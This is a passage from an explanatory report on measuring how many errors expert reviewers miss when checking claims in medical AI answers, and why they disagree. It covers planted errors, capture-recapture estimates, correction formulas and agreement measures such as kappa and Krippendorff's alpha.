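| Count them all as right | 20 ÷ 200 | 10% |
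| Leave them out | 20 ÷ 170 | 11.8% |
| Count them all as wrong | 50 ÷ 200 | 25% |

The result is best reported as a range, between 10% and 25%. Leaving out the undecided claims gives a single figure, but it assumes that they are wrong as often as the others. That is doubtful if the time limit mainly interrupts difficult checks. In the colchicine example, both undecided claims were wrong, while all four claims with completed checks were right.

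The range covers only the uncertainty from undecided claims, not chance in the selection of the 200 claims or mistakes in the completed verdicts. If reviewers overlooked errors among the 150 claims they marked right, the true error rate could exceed 25%.

Undecided claims can also change which system appears better. Suppose a second system has 30 wrong claims, 165 right and five undecided, which puts its error rate between 15% and 17.5%. If reviewers had marked every unfinished claim "right", the first system would have appeared better, with an error rate of 10% against 15%. Labelling those claims "undecided" shows that the review has not yet established which system makes fewer errors.

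Finishing the review of undecided claims is often worth the time. At 20 minutes each, the first system's 30 undecided claims would take ten hours. If 12 turned out to be wrong, its error rate would be 16%, within the second system's range, so the two systems would look about equally reliable.

Zhai and colleagues made the "uncertain" label useful by recording, for each of their 689 uncertain questions, the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Among questions that failed the first stage, about 3% of the answers in biology and medicine received this label, compared with roughly two thirds to three quarters in engineering and the humanities. Part of this gap exists because the team chose to treat subjects with less clear-cut answers cautiously, so a review should also publish its rules for using the label.

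Payment can discourage reviewers from choosing "undecided". In Wen's programming task, evaluators earned $2 if they said they were unsure. If they leaned one way with 75% confidence, they earned $4 when right and $2 when wrong, so guessing never paid less. The researchers chose these payments because they wanted evaluators to commit. A claim-level review should pay the same for "undecided" as for any other verdict, but require a reason and a note of what the reviewer checked, so that reviewers don't use the label to skip hard claims.

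In a claim-level review, reviewers should label a claim "right" only if they have seen evidence for it. If they have merely found nothing wrong by the time limit, the correct label is "undecided". Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could choose "Unsure", but the five-minute exemption also let them approve a question without fully checking its rationale.

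## How many errors do expert reviewers miss?

Reviewers miss many errors even without a strict time limit. Cecil and Freedman (2026) found in *Beyond Majority Vote* that first-pass reviewers flagged only about a fifth of the passages that later reviewers judged wrong. The true share is uncertain because of how the researchers chose which passages to recheck.

### Errors that passed the first review

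Cecil and Freedman's dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to insert a factual error into each of its 140 answers. Software split the answers into sections at line breaks, so one section could contain several claims.

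The 20 first-pass reviewers were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then judged its sections. They earned a salary or an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to hurry. In 1,741 sections, at least two reviewers gave a verdict and all who did so agreed that there was a claim to check. They unanimously found an error in six of those sections.

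GPT-5 then searched for errors, and the researchers collected 834 sections where something suggested that a verdict might be wrong.

| Why the section needed another look | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass reviewers disagreed with one another | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 flagged an error | 389 |
| The prompt should have produced an error, but nobody flagged one | 35 |
| First-pass reviewers flagged an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |

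Two groups of adjudicators reviewed all 834 sections. The 21 medical experts were general practitioners who relied on what they already knew, while the 156 fact-checkers had to look for published evidence. Both groups also read the comments that first-pass reviewers and GPT-5 had written about suspected errors. The medical experts judged 692 sections (83%) wrong, and the fact-checkers judged 596 (71%) wrong.

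When first-pass reviewers and adjudicators disagreed, it was almost always because the first-pass reviewer had accepted an error as correct. With every section weighted equally, a first-pass reviewer accepted what a medical expert rejected in 70.3% of comparisons, and the opposite happened in 2.6%. The figures for fact-checkers were 63.6% and 4.8%. In 35% of their initial verdicts, the medical experts found incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

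Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that reviewers mark as wrong. Judged against the medical experts' verdicts, it was 37% for the AI researchers, 22% for the students and 12% for the medical professionals. The groups reviewed different sections, which may account for part of the ranking. But the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could work from memory. That would explain why the professionals had the lowest sensitivity, and it supports the rule that reviewers should mark a claim "right" only if they have seen evidence for it.

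### Why the figures are not a plain miss rate

The researchers chose the 834 sections because the verdicts conflicted or an expected error had not turned up. This selection makes reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose an answer set has 100 errors and two reviewers each catch 80 of them, independently. Both catch 64, only one catches 32, and neither catches 4. If a team rechecks only the errors that at least one reviewer missed, it will look at 36, of which each reviewer caught 16. Each reviewer's sensitivity would then appear to be 44% instead of 80%.

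Cecil and Freedman therefore also calculated sensitivity over about 1,700 sections, including those that never went to an adjudicator. It was 21% measured against the medical experts' verdicts and 20% measured against the fact-checkers'. These are better estimates than the figures for the selected sections alone, but they could still be too high or too low.

The reviewers' measured detection rates may be too high because sections that nobody flagged counted as correct. If those sections contain errors that neither the reviewers nor GPT-5 noticed, the reviewers missed even more errors than the study shows.

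These figures may be too low because the adjudicators knew that earlier reviewers had noticed problems. Medical experts reported an error in 65% of their verdicts before reading the reviewers' comments and in 85% afterwards. Some of the extra errors were probably real. But in the follow-up question, the experts were told to assume that the comments were correct, which made it harder to reject a persuasive but mistaken one. The experts' verdicts could also be wrong, since two experts who judged the same section disagreed in 22 of 114 cases.

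The two stages also used different definitions of an error, so first-pass reviewers missed some errors that they had not been asked to look for. They were told not to verify references, and their section verdicts did not cover missing information. The medical experts were told that a non-existent publication could be a minor error. Of the sections the experts judged wrong, 21% had a comment about a citation and 22% had one about missing information.

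A similar pattern appeared in a second dataset, MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which experts had already marked the errors. GPT-5 flagged errors in 65 sections that the experts had left unmarked, and medical adjudicators confirmed 51 of them (78%). Some were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around a fetus. Others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the test.

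The adjudicators also reviewed 59 sections in which MedExpert recorded an error that GPT-5 had not flagged, and confirmed errors in only 32. Published lists of errors can therefore include false alarms as well as omit real errors. Cecil and Freedman warn against treating this review as an audit of MedExpert, because their definition of an error was broader than the original one.

### Using an answer and auditing it

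Automation bias, or trusting a machine's advice too readily, can affect even people who can check that advice. A doctor may follow a wrong recommendation or stop looking for problems because the software hasn't flagged any.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, is a randomised trial of this effect. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

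Doctors with error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages cover all six cases, so if both groups scored the same on the three unaltered cases, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

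This trial measured how bad advice affects care, not how well doctors audit an answer. The doctors had to diagnose a patient and weren't asked to grade the recommendations. A doctor could notice the planted error and still reach the wrong diagnosis, or miss the error but get the diagnosis right by ignoring the model. Reviewers in an audit know that the answer may be wrong and have no patient to treat, so they should catch more errors than a doctor who is using the answer. However, the first-pass reviewers in MDHJudgments were also auditing, and they missed many errors.

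Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that did measure detection. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Ashoo cautions against applying the result to experienced doctors. He does not specify whether the clinicians knew they were supposed to look for errors, which also matters.

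Ashoo also points out that there is little direct evidence on whether doctors can spot a faulty conclusion when every citation behind it is accurate. This is a serious gap for research answers. The colchicine recommendation for "all patients" is that kind of error, and a reviewer who only compares numbers with the trial report will not find it.

People are poor judges of whether AI has misled them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and the students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 students, AI improved accuracy overall. But both the 65 students who improved and the 26 who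 did worse rated AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. A team therefore can't find the errors its reviewers missed by asking them how confident they are.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to insert known errors among the claims and count how many the reviewers catch. If they mark 30 of 50 planted errors as wrong, their sensitivity is 60%. With only 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%.

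Researchers have tested medical journal reviewers by planting errors in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that, in a trial with data from 418 reviewers, those without training found an average of 2.7 out of nine errors, or 30%. This shows that qualified people can miss most planted errors, but it does not predict how many errors claim-level reviewers would miss, because they must give a verdict on every statement, while peer reviewers read a whole paper and comment on whatever they notice.

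The result depends on which errors the team plants. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 altered numbers but only 12 of 30 overstated conclusions. Their overall sensitivity is again 60%. If four fifths of the AI system's real errors are overstated conclusions and the rest are altered numbers, the reviewers' sensitivity in practice will be about 50%. The planted errors should therefore resemble those the system makes. In the colchicine answer, the team could swap the event rates of the two groups, or remove the words that limit a finding to people who have just had a heart attack.

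Planting an omission is difficult. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from clinical notes to test whether language models could detect the omissions. About a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed a later check. The others failed mostly because traces of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

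The original text must also be accurate. Fox and colleagues started with 98 reference notes written by clinicians and found that all of them differed materially from their transcripts, so they corrected the notes first. Without this step, a reviewer who finds a real error in a supposedly clean claim will appear to have raised a false alarm.

Planted errors should be mixed in with ordinary claims and look like them, so that reviewers check both in the same way. Reviewers who know that some claims are tests may still try harder than usual, which would make the measured sensitivity too high. The team must also remove the planted errors before it calculates the AI system's error rate.

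### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A team can also estimate misses from real errors, without planting any, if two reviewers check the same claims independently. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b* and they have *m* in common, then:

estimated total errors = a × b ÷ m

Suppose Anna finds 24 errors, Ben finds 20, and 12 errors appear on both lists. Ben found 12 of Anna's 24, which suggests that he catches about half of all errors. If his 20 are half of all the errors, there are 40 in total. Together they found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, so an estimated eight remain that neither saw. Anna's estimated sensitivity is 24/40, or 60%.

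Ecologists use this method, known as capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. They mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many animals in the next catch are marked.

The formula assumes that Ben is no more likely to find an error Anna found than one she missed. In practice, both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance and the estimated total is too low. Suppose there are 100 errors, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. Each reviewer catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, and about 34 of these are the same. The formula gives a total of 74, which is 26 too few.

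In the extreme case, neither reviewer could find some of the errors. If the claims that Anna and Ben checked contained another 20 errors that only a kidney specialist would recognise, their counts would still be 24, 20 and 12, and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60. So the estimate is best treated as a minimum when the reviewers have similar training and use the same sources.

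The estimate can also be too high. If Anna is a cardiologist who mostly finds clinical errors and Ben is a statistician who mostly finds numerical ones, their overlap will be small even if together they miss few errors. False alarms have the same effect because the other reviewer is unlikely to repeat them. An adjudicator should therefore confirm every reported error before anyone applies the formula.

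Small counts make the estimate unstable. An overlap of nine instead of 12 would raise it from 40 to 53, and an overlap of 15 would lower it to 32.

### Correcting an observed error rate

A team can correct the error rate its reviewers report if it knows their sensitivity and their specificity (the share of correct claims they mark as correct). To measure specificity, the team can include claims it has already verified as correct.

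Reviewers mark two kinds of claim as wrong: real errors that they catch and correct claims that they reject by mistake. So:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. Suppose reviewers mark 8% of claims as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98. Then:

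true rate = (0.08 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.58 = 10.3%

For 1,000 claims, the verdicts would break down like this:

| | Truly wrong | Truly correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Marked correct | 41 | 879 | 920 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Reviewers missed 41 errors but also raised 18 false alarms, which partly offset the shortfall. If the team ignored specificity and divided 8% by 0.60, it would get 13.3%, which is too high.

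When errors are rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the corrected error rate a lot. The next table shows the true error rate behind an observed 8% for different combinations of miss rate and false-alarm rate.

| | Sensitivity 0.40 | Sensitivity 0.60 | Sensitivity 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity 1.00 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Specificity 0.98 | 15.8% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Specificity 0.95 | 8.6% | 5.5% | 4.0% |

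With a specificity of 92%, the true rate would be zero, because false alarms alone would produce the observed 8%. The team therefore needs a good estimate of specificity as well as sensitivity. If reviewers wrongly reject four of 200 verified claims, the estimated specificity is 98%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to 99%. That uncertainty alone would allow a true error rate from about 5.5% to 12%. A published correction should show this range.

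The two measures must also come from the same process as the observed rate. If an adjudicator settles disputed claims before the team calculates the rate, the planted errors and verified claims must go through adjudication too.

The team can test the corrected figure by rechecking a random sample of the claims that reviewers marked correct. In this example, 41 of the 920 are wrong, so a careful recheck of 200 should find about nine errors. This method uses the system's real errors, and random selection avoids the main problem with the pool in MDHJudgments. But at ten minutes per claim, the recheck would take 33 hours, mostly spent confirming correct claims, and it can miss errors too.

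### Adding a second reviewer

Evidence from a related task suggests that two reviewers miss much less than one. When researchers prepare a systematic review, they screen the abstracts of thousands of studies to find the relevant ones. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) cites a randomised trial in which single screeners missed an average of 13% of relevant studies and pairs missed 3%.

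The unrounded figures also show that paired screeners share blind spots. Single screeners had a sensitivity of 86.6%, so pairs would have missed 1.8% of relevant studies if their mistakes had been independent, but they missed 2.5%. In another review that Affengruber and colleagues describe, pairs of screeners wrongly excluded 11 of 134 relevant publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. The researchers recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of the included studies. A third person reading the same abstracts would probably have found fewer of them.

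Adding a second reviewer helps less when each reviewer catches few errors. At a sensitivity of 21%, two independent reviewers would together catch 38% of errors, and four would catch 61%. If a pilot produces similar figures, the team should first find out why its reviewers miss so much. They may need better access to papers, for example, or a rule requiring them to find a source.

The gain in sensitivity also depends on flagging every claim that either reviewer rejects. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of correct claims, two working independently will flag about 4% of them. An adjudicator should therefore examine the claims that only one reviewer rejected.

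### Showing one claim at a time

There is only indirect evidence that people find more errors when they see claims one at a time. In MDHJudgments, ratings of whole answers were only loosely related to the share of sections with errors (correlation −0.39), and most of the longer answers with the highest possible accuracy rating had an error in at least one section. But first-pass reviewers missed many of the sections with errors even when they reviewed answers section by section, so splitting an answer into paragraphs did not make them thorough.

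When Fox and colleagues asked language models to judge a whole clinical note, most could barely tell a note with a missing fact from a complete one. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the better of two versions of this method flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

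Human reviewers may gain less from such a list. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so doctors may not share the models' weakness. A fair test would give two similar groups of reviewers the same planted errors and the same total time, with one group checking separate claims and the other checking whole answers.

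### Letting a model suggest errors

Machine suggestions have the strongest direct evidence for medical answers, but also the clearest risk. In MDHJudgments, GPT-5 caught 71% of the errors that the medical experts recognised and 80% of those that the fact-checkers recognised, while a first-pass reviewer caught about a fifth. Both groups agreed with 90% of GPT-5's flags.

The comparison favours GPT-5 because its own suggestions helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. Cecil and Freedman therefore repeated the test with new runs whose suggestions had not influenced the selection. GPT-5 then caught 67% and 74%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 59% and 65%. These figures are lower but still far above the first-pass reviewers' figures. Human reviewers remained useful because they caught some errors that GPT-5 missed.

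A team that checks a model's flags only against its reviewers' first-pass verdicts may discard a useful tool. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which all first-pass reviewers agreed, just 2% of GPT-5's flags appeared correct. Most of the apparent false alarms were errors that the reviewers had missed.

Models can also miss nearly all of the errors they are asked to find. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of details that people had extracted from published studies, then asked a model to check it. The model flagged one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random pieces of text. It missed all seven wrong study objectives and all 40 cells with swapped entries, and it sometimes cited page numbers to support wrong entries. Newer models may do much better, but a team should test its own model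 with planted errors before relying on it.

The main risk is automation bias. The team can have reviewers record their own verdict before they see any suggestions. It can also include a few suggestions it knows to be false and count how many of these the reviewers accept. If they accept most of them, a rise in reported errors will not mean that the review has become more accurate.

### Training reviewers

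Training appears to help only slightly. In the peer-review trial that Cochrane summarises, trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine errors (36%), compared with 2.7 (30%) for untrained reviewers. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty. Emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods and results.

The *NEJM AI* trial shows that doctors could still be misled by faulty advice after 20 hours of training on AI. Ashoo reports that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't establish that because every doctor in it had received the training.

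Neither trial tested training for claim-level review. Practice claims with immediate feedback might work better than a general course, because reviewers would learn which kinds of error they tend to overlook. A team can test this at little expense by planting one set of errors before the training and a different set after it. If some reviewers start with one set and some with the other, a difference in difficulty won't be mistaken for progress.

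## Why do experts disagree, and what should be done about it?

Experts may give the same claim different verdicts because one of them made a mistake, the instructions were unclear, they found different evidence, or the evidence is uncertain. The team needs to recheck verdicts that differ, but the right response depends on why the experts disagreed.

### Four causes and their remedies

The colchicine example can illustrate all four causes.

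| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A reviewer reads COLCOT's placebo event rate as 1.7% instead of 7.1% and marks a correct claim wrong | A second reader |
| Unclear guideline | Diarrhoea rates were 9.7% and 8.9%. One reviewer accepts "about as common", and another thinks the phrase needs a statistical test | A written rule, applied to every claim it affects |
| Different evidence | On whether colchicine prevents cardiovascular events after a heart attack, one reviewer has read COLCOT and another has read CLEAR SYNERGY | An exchange of sources, then fresh verdicts |
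| Medical uncertainty | Both reviewers have read both trials and the Cochrane review but weigh them differently | Both verdicts published, with reasons |

Reviewers should record their sources and a short reason with each label, because labels alone don't show why reviewers disagree. If two reviewers cite different trials, the team can show each of them the other's source. If one then changes their verdict, the disagreement came from missing evidence. If neither does, the guideline may be unclear or the medicine uncertain.

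*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, a 2026 analysis of doctors' verdicts on whether AI answers met set criteria, suggests that replacing unusually strict or lenient reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Gaps in the information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference (odds ratio 1.01).

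That is a reason to look for missing information before attributing disagreement to medical uncertainty. But the information gaps explained only about 3% of the variation, and much of the rest could be slips. Doctors can also agree that an answer should mention uncertainty while disagreeing about what the evidence shows, so medical uncertainty may matter more when they judge whether a claim is true.

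### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of claims that receive the same verdict from both reviewers. It is easy to understand, but two reviewers who mark nearly everything "right" will often agree even if neither reads the claims. Chance-corrected measures allow for this:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The measures differ in how they estimate chance.

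**Cohen's kappa** uses each reviewer's own labelling habits. If the reviewers mark shares *p* and *q* of the claims "right", the formula, as given in *NPCBench* (2026), a test on a cancer of the upper throat, is:

chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

**Gwet's AC1** assumes that reviewers guess on only some of the claims. With two labels and an average share *r* marked "right", its formula is:

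chance agreement = 2 × r × (1 − r)

**Krippendorff's alpha** compares disagreements instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

It works with any number of reviewers and with missing verdicts. It can also treat "supported" versus "partly supported" as a smaller disagreement than "supported" versus "contradicted".

The next table applies these measures to two invented sets of 100 claims. Reviewers agree on 90 claims in each set, but wrong claims are rare in one set and common in the other.

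| | Few wrong claims | Balanced claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "right" | 88 | 45 |
| Both say "wrong" | 2 | 45 |
| Only reviewer A says "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Only reviewer B says "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the set with few wrong claims, each reviewer marks 93 claims "right". For kappa, chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, so:

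kappa = (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23

For AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, so:

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.13) ÷ (1 − 0.13) = 0.89

Both figures are correct. AC1 is high because the reviewers will probably give the next claim the same verdict. Kappa is low because they rarely agree on which claims are wrong. Twelve claims got a "wrong" from at least one reviewer, but only two got it from both. Those 12 claims matter most in a review meant to find errors, and reporting AC1 (0.89) alone would hide the disagreement about them.

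A team should therefore publish the counts as well as the coefficients. It should also be wary of grading agreement in words. On a common scale that Joseph and colleagues cite, a kappa of 0.23 is "fair" and 0.80 is "substantial", although the reviewers in the table agreed equally often in both cases. Kappa will tend to fall as AI systems make fewer errors, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

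### Four physicians and a kappa of 0.16

The same pattern appears in a real claim-level review. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered 60 questions about prostate and breast cancer, split its answers into 404 facts, and marked each fact true or false against medical guidelines. Four physicians independently judged whether each mark was correct.

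All four physicians agreed in 85% of cases, split two against two in 4%, and had a single dissenter in the other 11%. On average, any two physicians agreed about 92% of the time. Yet alpha and Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, were both only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues call the low scores an artefact of unbalanced labels, because most of the model's marks were correct.

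Label imbalance does explain much of it. In *MedPRMBench*, a test of whether AI models can find errors in medical reasoning, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report lower agreement between physicians (84.7%) but a much higher kappa (0.69). About a third of the steps in the faulty reasoning contained errors, so the labels were far more balanced.

Calling the low kappa an artefact is too reassuring, because the physicians hardly ever agreed that the model had made a mistake. For kappa to be 0.16 when pairs agree 92% of the time, about 5% of all the physicians' verdicts must have been "incorrect". Split decisions account for nearly all of these, which leaves at most one or two of the 404 facts on which all four physicians thought the model's mark was wrong.

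This matters because the majority verdict counted, and a fifth physician settled only the ties. If a lone dissenter had noticed a real mistake, the other three would have outvoted them. This is plausible because Cecil and Freedman found that first-pass reviewers mostly err by accepting errors. Vladika and colleagues report that the system caught 47% of the false facts in this set, but that figure is too high if the vote left out false facts that the system had missed.

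### Agreement depends on the task

Agreement can also vary widely within one study. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements about answers to 200 questions. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old, had answered each question with and without document search. Two experts independently judged a sample from each task.

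| Task | Items judged twice | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Match a cited reference to a retrieved passage | 416 | 0.93 |
| Decide whether a passage supports a required fact | 1,280 | 0.76 |
| Decide whether an answer contains a required fact | 328 | 0.74 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 972 | 0.51 |

The experts matched references mostly by comparing details such as titles, source names and web addresses. Judging correctness draws on a clinician's knowledge, and Kim and colleagues suggest that differences in knowledge and experience explain the lower agreement on correctness. Two other factors may contribute. The researchers merged "partial support" with "support" when they calculated agreement for the two middle tasks, which removed one source of disagreement from those tasks. And if most statements were correct, label imbalance would have lowered alpha for correctness.

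Kim and colleagues argue that comparisons between the models are still reliable because the same expert judged all the answers to a given question. That works if the expert is equally strict with every answer, but not if only one model makes a claim the expert lacks the knowledge to judge.

Experts can disagree even when they don't have to decide what is true. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, tested their own company's literature search tool. Three biomedical experts judged whether answers stated, contradicted or did not address each fact on a required list. Their agreement on whether an answer stated a fact (alpha = 0.53) was well below Kim's 0.74 for a similar task. Many disputes were about whether an answer stated the fact or did not address it, which suggests the experts needed a clearer rule on how closely the wording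 had to match.

Before the experts began, Dorm and Vesterbacka set minimum alphas of 0.80 for this question and 0.667 for the three-way label. Agreement fell below both, so they did not declare their automatic judge adequate, even though it matched most of the majority verdicts. Setting a minimum in advance makes poor agreement harder to explain away.

### Is a single verdict the wrong target?

Joseph and colleagues argue that asking for one verdict on a medical claim may be a mistake. In their study, the five experts who checked health claims from Reddit all received the same ten trial abstracts for each claim, but their verdicts on the final five claims had a kappa of only 0.12. They agreed much more on whether a trial had tested a relevant treatment (0.71) than on whether it had measured a relevant outcome (0.20). When they gave an opinion based on their own knowledge, kappa was −0.18,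 which means they agreed less than would be expected by chance.

The argument has three parts:

- **Some claims can't be tested.** A trial may be unethical or impractical, or too specific for anyone to run.
- **Many claims are incomplete.** One person wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, and others took it to mean skipping periods.
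- **Experts have different standards for truth.** Suppose a claim promises that pineapple juice will relieve sinus problems within days. One expert may see a minor inaccuracy because the juice might help slowly, while another sees a dangerous falsehood.

Experts who chose different labels often wrote similar explanations, and they often accepted one another's reasoning in discussion. Joseph and colleagues therefore want fact-checking systems to use conversation to clarify the question and present several expert views, instead of returning a label.

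The agreement figures support this less strongly than they seem to. All five experts gave three of the five claims the same label, "No Relevant Abstracts". If the researchers used the standard kappa for several reviewers, pairs of experts agreed about 70% of the time, and the kappa is low partly because one label was so common. Five claims are also too few to estimate agreement precisely.

Some disagreements that look subjective come from an unclear rule, as a case from an earlier round shows. The claim was that prednisone, a steroid, reduces kidney inflammation in people with lupus. After reading the same abstracts, one expert found support, another partial support and another partial refutation. A fourth found nothing relevant, because every group in the trials had received prednisone, so the trials could not isolate its effect. A rule that evidence must compare patients who received a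 treatment with patients who did not would have settled much of this dispute.

The pineapple example is a good argument for asking about truth and harm separately. Both experts could then mark the promise of quick relief "false" and differ only in their harm ratings.

Claims in research answers are also often more precise than Reddit posts. A single verdict is enough for the claim that COLCOT reported diarrhoea in 9.7% of the colchicine group. "Colchicine prevents cardiovascular events after a heart attack" is harder to judge, because the verdict depends on which patients, outcomes and trials the reviewer considers. A team can split or rewrite such claims, or accept more than one verdict. But precise wording won't remove every disagreement. The experts in Kim's study judged individual statements from answers to medical questions, and their agreement on correctness was only moderate.

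### Calibration rounds and clearer guidelines

In a calibration round, reviewers independently judge the same small batch, compare their verdicts and help revise the guideline before the main review. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that at least two experts work through a sample of, for example, 40 to 50 articles. Their discussion may show that the project needs a new label or should merge two existing ones.

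An easy batch of claims may not expose gaps in the guideline. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on building AI models for legal and other professional work, recommends a varied batch with many borderline claims. It also recommends checking the guideline for ambiguous definitions and unclear scales before any expert sees it. It cites a study in which 77% of guidelines for human evaluation had at least one weakness of this kind. The advice comes from experience, and the report doesn't measure how much it improves agreement.

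Revising a guideline doesn't always improve agreement. Joseph's team clarified its label definitions after the first round, but agreement remained low on the next five claims. For the final round, the team removed claims that trials could not test, specified the patients, treatment and outcome for each claim, and improved the search for abstracts, yet agreement was still low. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), where annotators marked the outcomes reported in trial abstracts, average kappa was 0.748 with the original guideline and 0.738 with the revised one.

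Neither study can isolate the effect of revising the guideline, because the claims or abstracts changed at the same time. In a fair test, similar groups of reviewers would check the same claims using different versions of the guideline.

Teams also shouldn't maximise agreement alone, because experts can agree on a wrong verdict. Under a rule that every recommendation is wrong, experts would agree perfectly on recommendations but give many false verdicts. A team should therefore test a new rule on claims with known answers, such as planted errors, and check that accuracy rises along with agreement.

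### Matching specialty to claim

Reviewers are more likely to disagree over evidence when one of them doesn't know the field's main trials. In Dorm and Vesterbacka's study, agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for questions on sepsis and 0.52 for cardiology, but only 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology. All three experts judged the same core questions, so some were probably working outside their own field. This is only weak evidence that specialty matters, because the immunology figure rests on just 16 claims.

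The HealthBench analysis found many small differences between specialties, but no specialty stood out. This doesn't settle whether reviewers should be matched to questions in their own specialty, because reviewers from every specialty could be equally reliable on average and still do better on their own subject.

Chen and colleagues advise making a sub-specialty match a firm requirement when choosing reviewers. For medical research answers, matching reviewers to individual claims would take less specialist time, since a cardiologist needs to check the recommendation for "all patients" but not COLCOT's enrolment figure.

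Reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same errors. When a claim could change an answer's conclusion, it may be worth pairing a cardiologist with a statistician, even though they will disagree more often.

### A second reader

A second reader can catch slips, and one recent study allows a rough estimate of the benefit. For *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had AI models write difficult multiple-choice questions for a test called MedEvalArena. Five physicians answered 90 of them. Thirty questions had one physician each, and the other 60 had two, with a third settling any disagreement.

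| | One physician | Two physicians, with a third for disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 | 60 |
| Final answer correct | 22 (73.3%) | 55 (91.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 55.6% to 85.8% | 81.9% to 96.4% |

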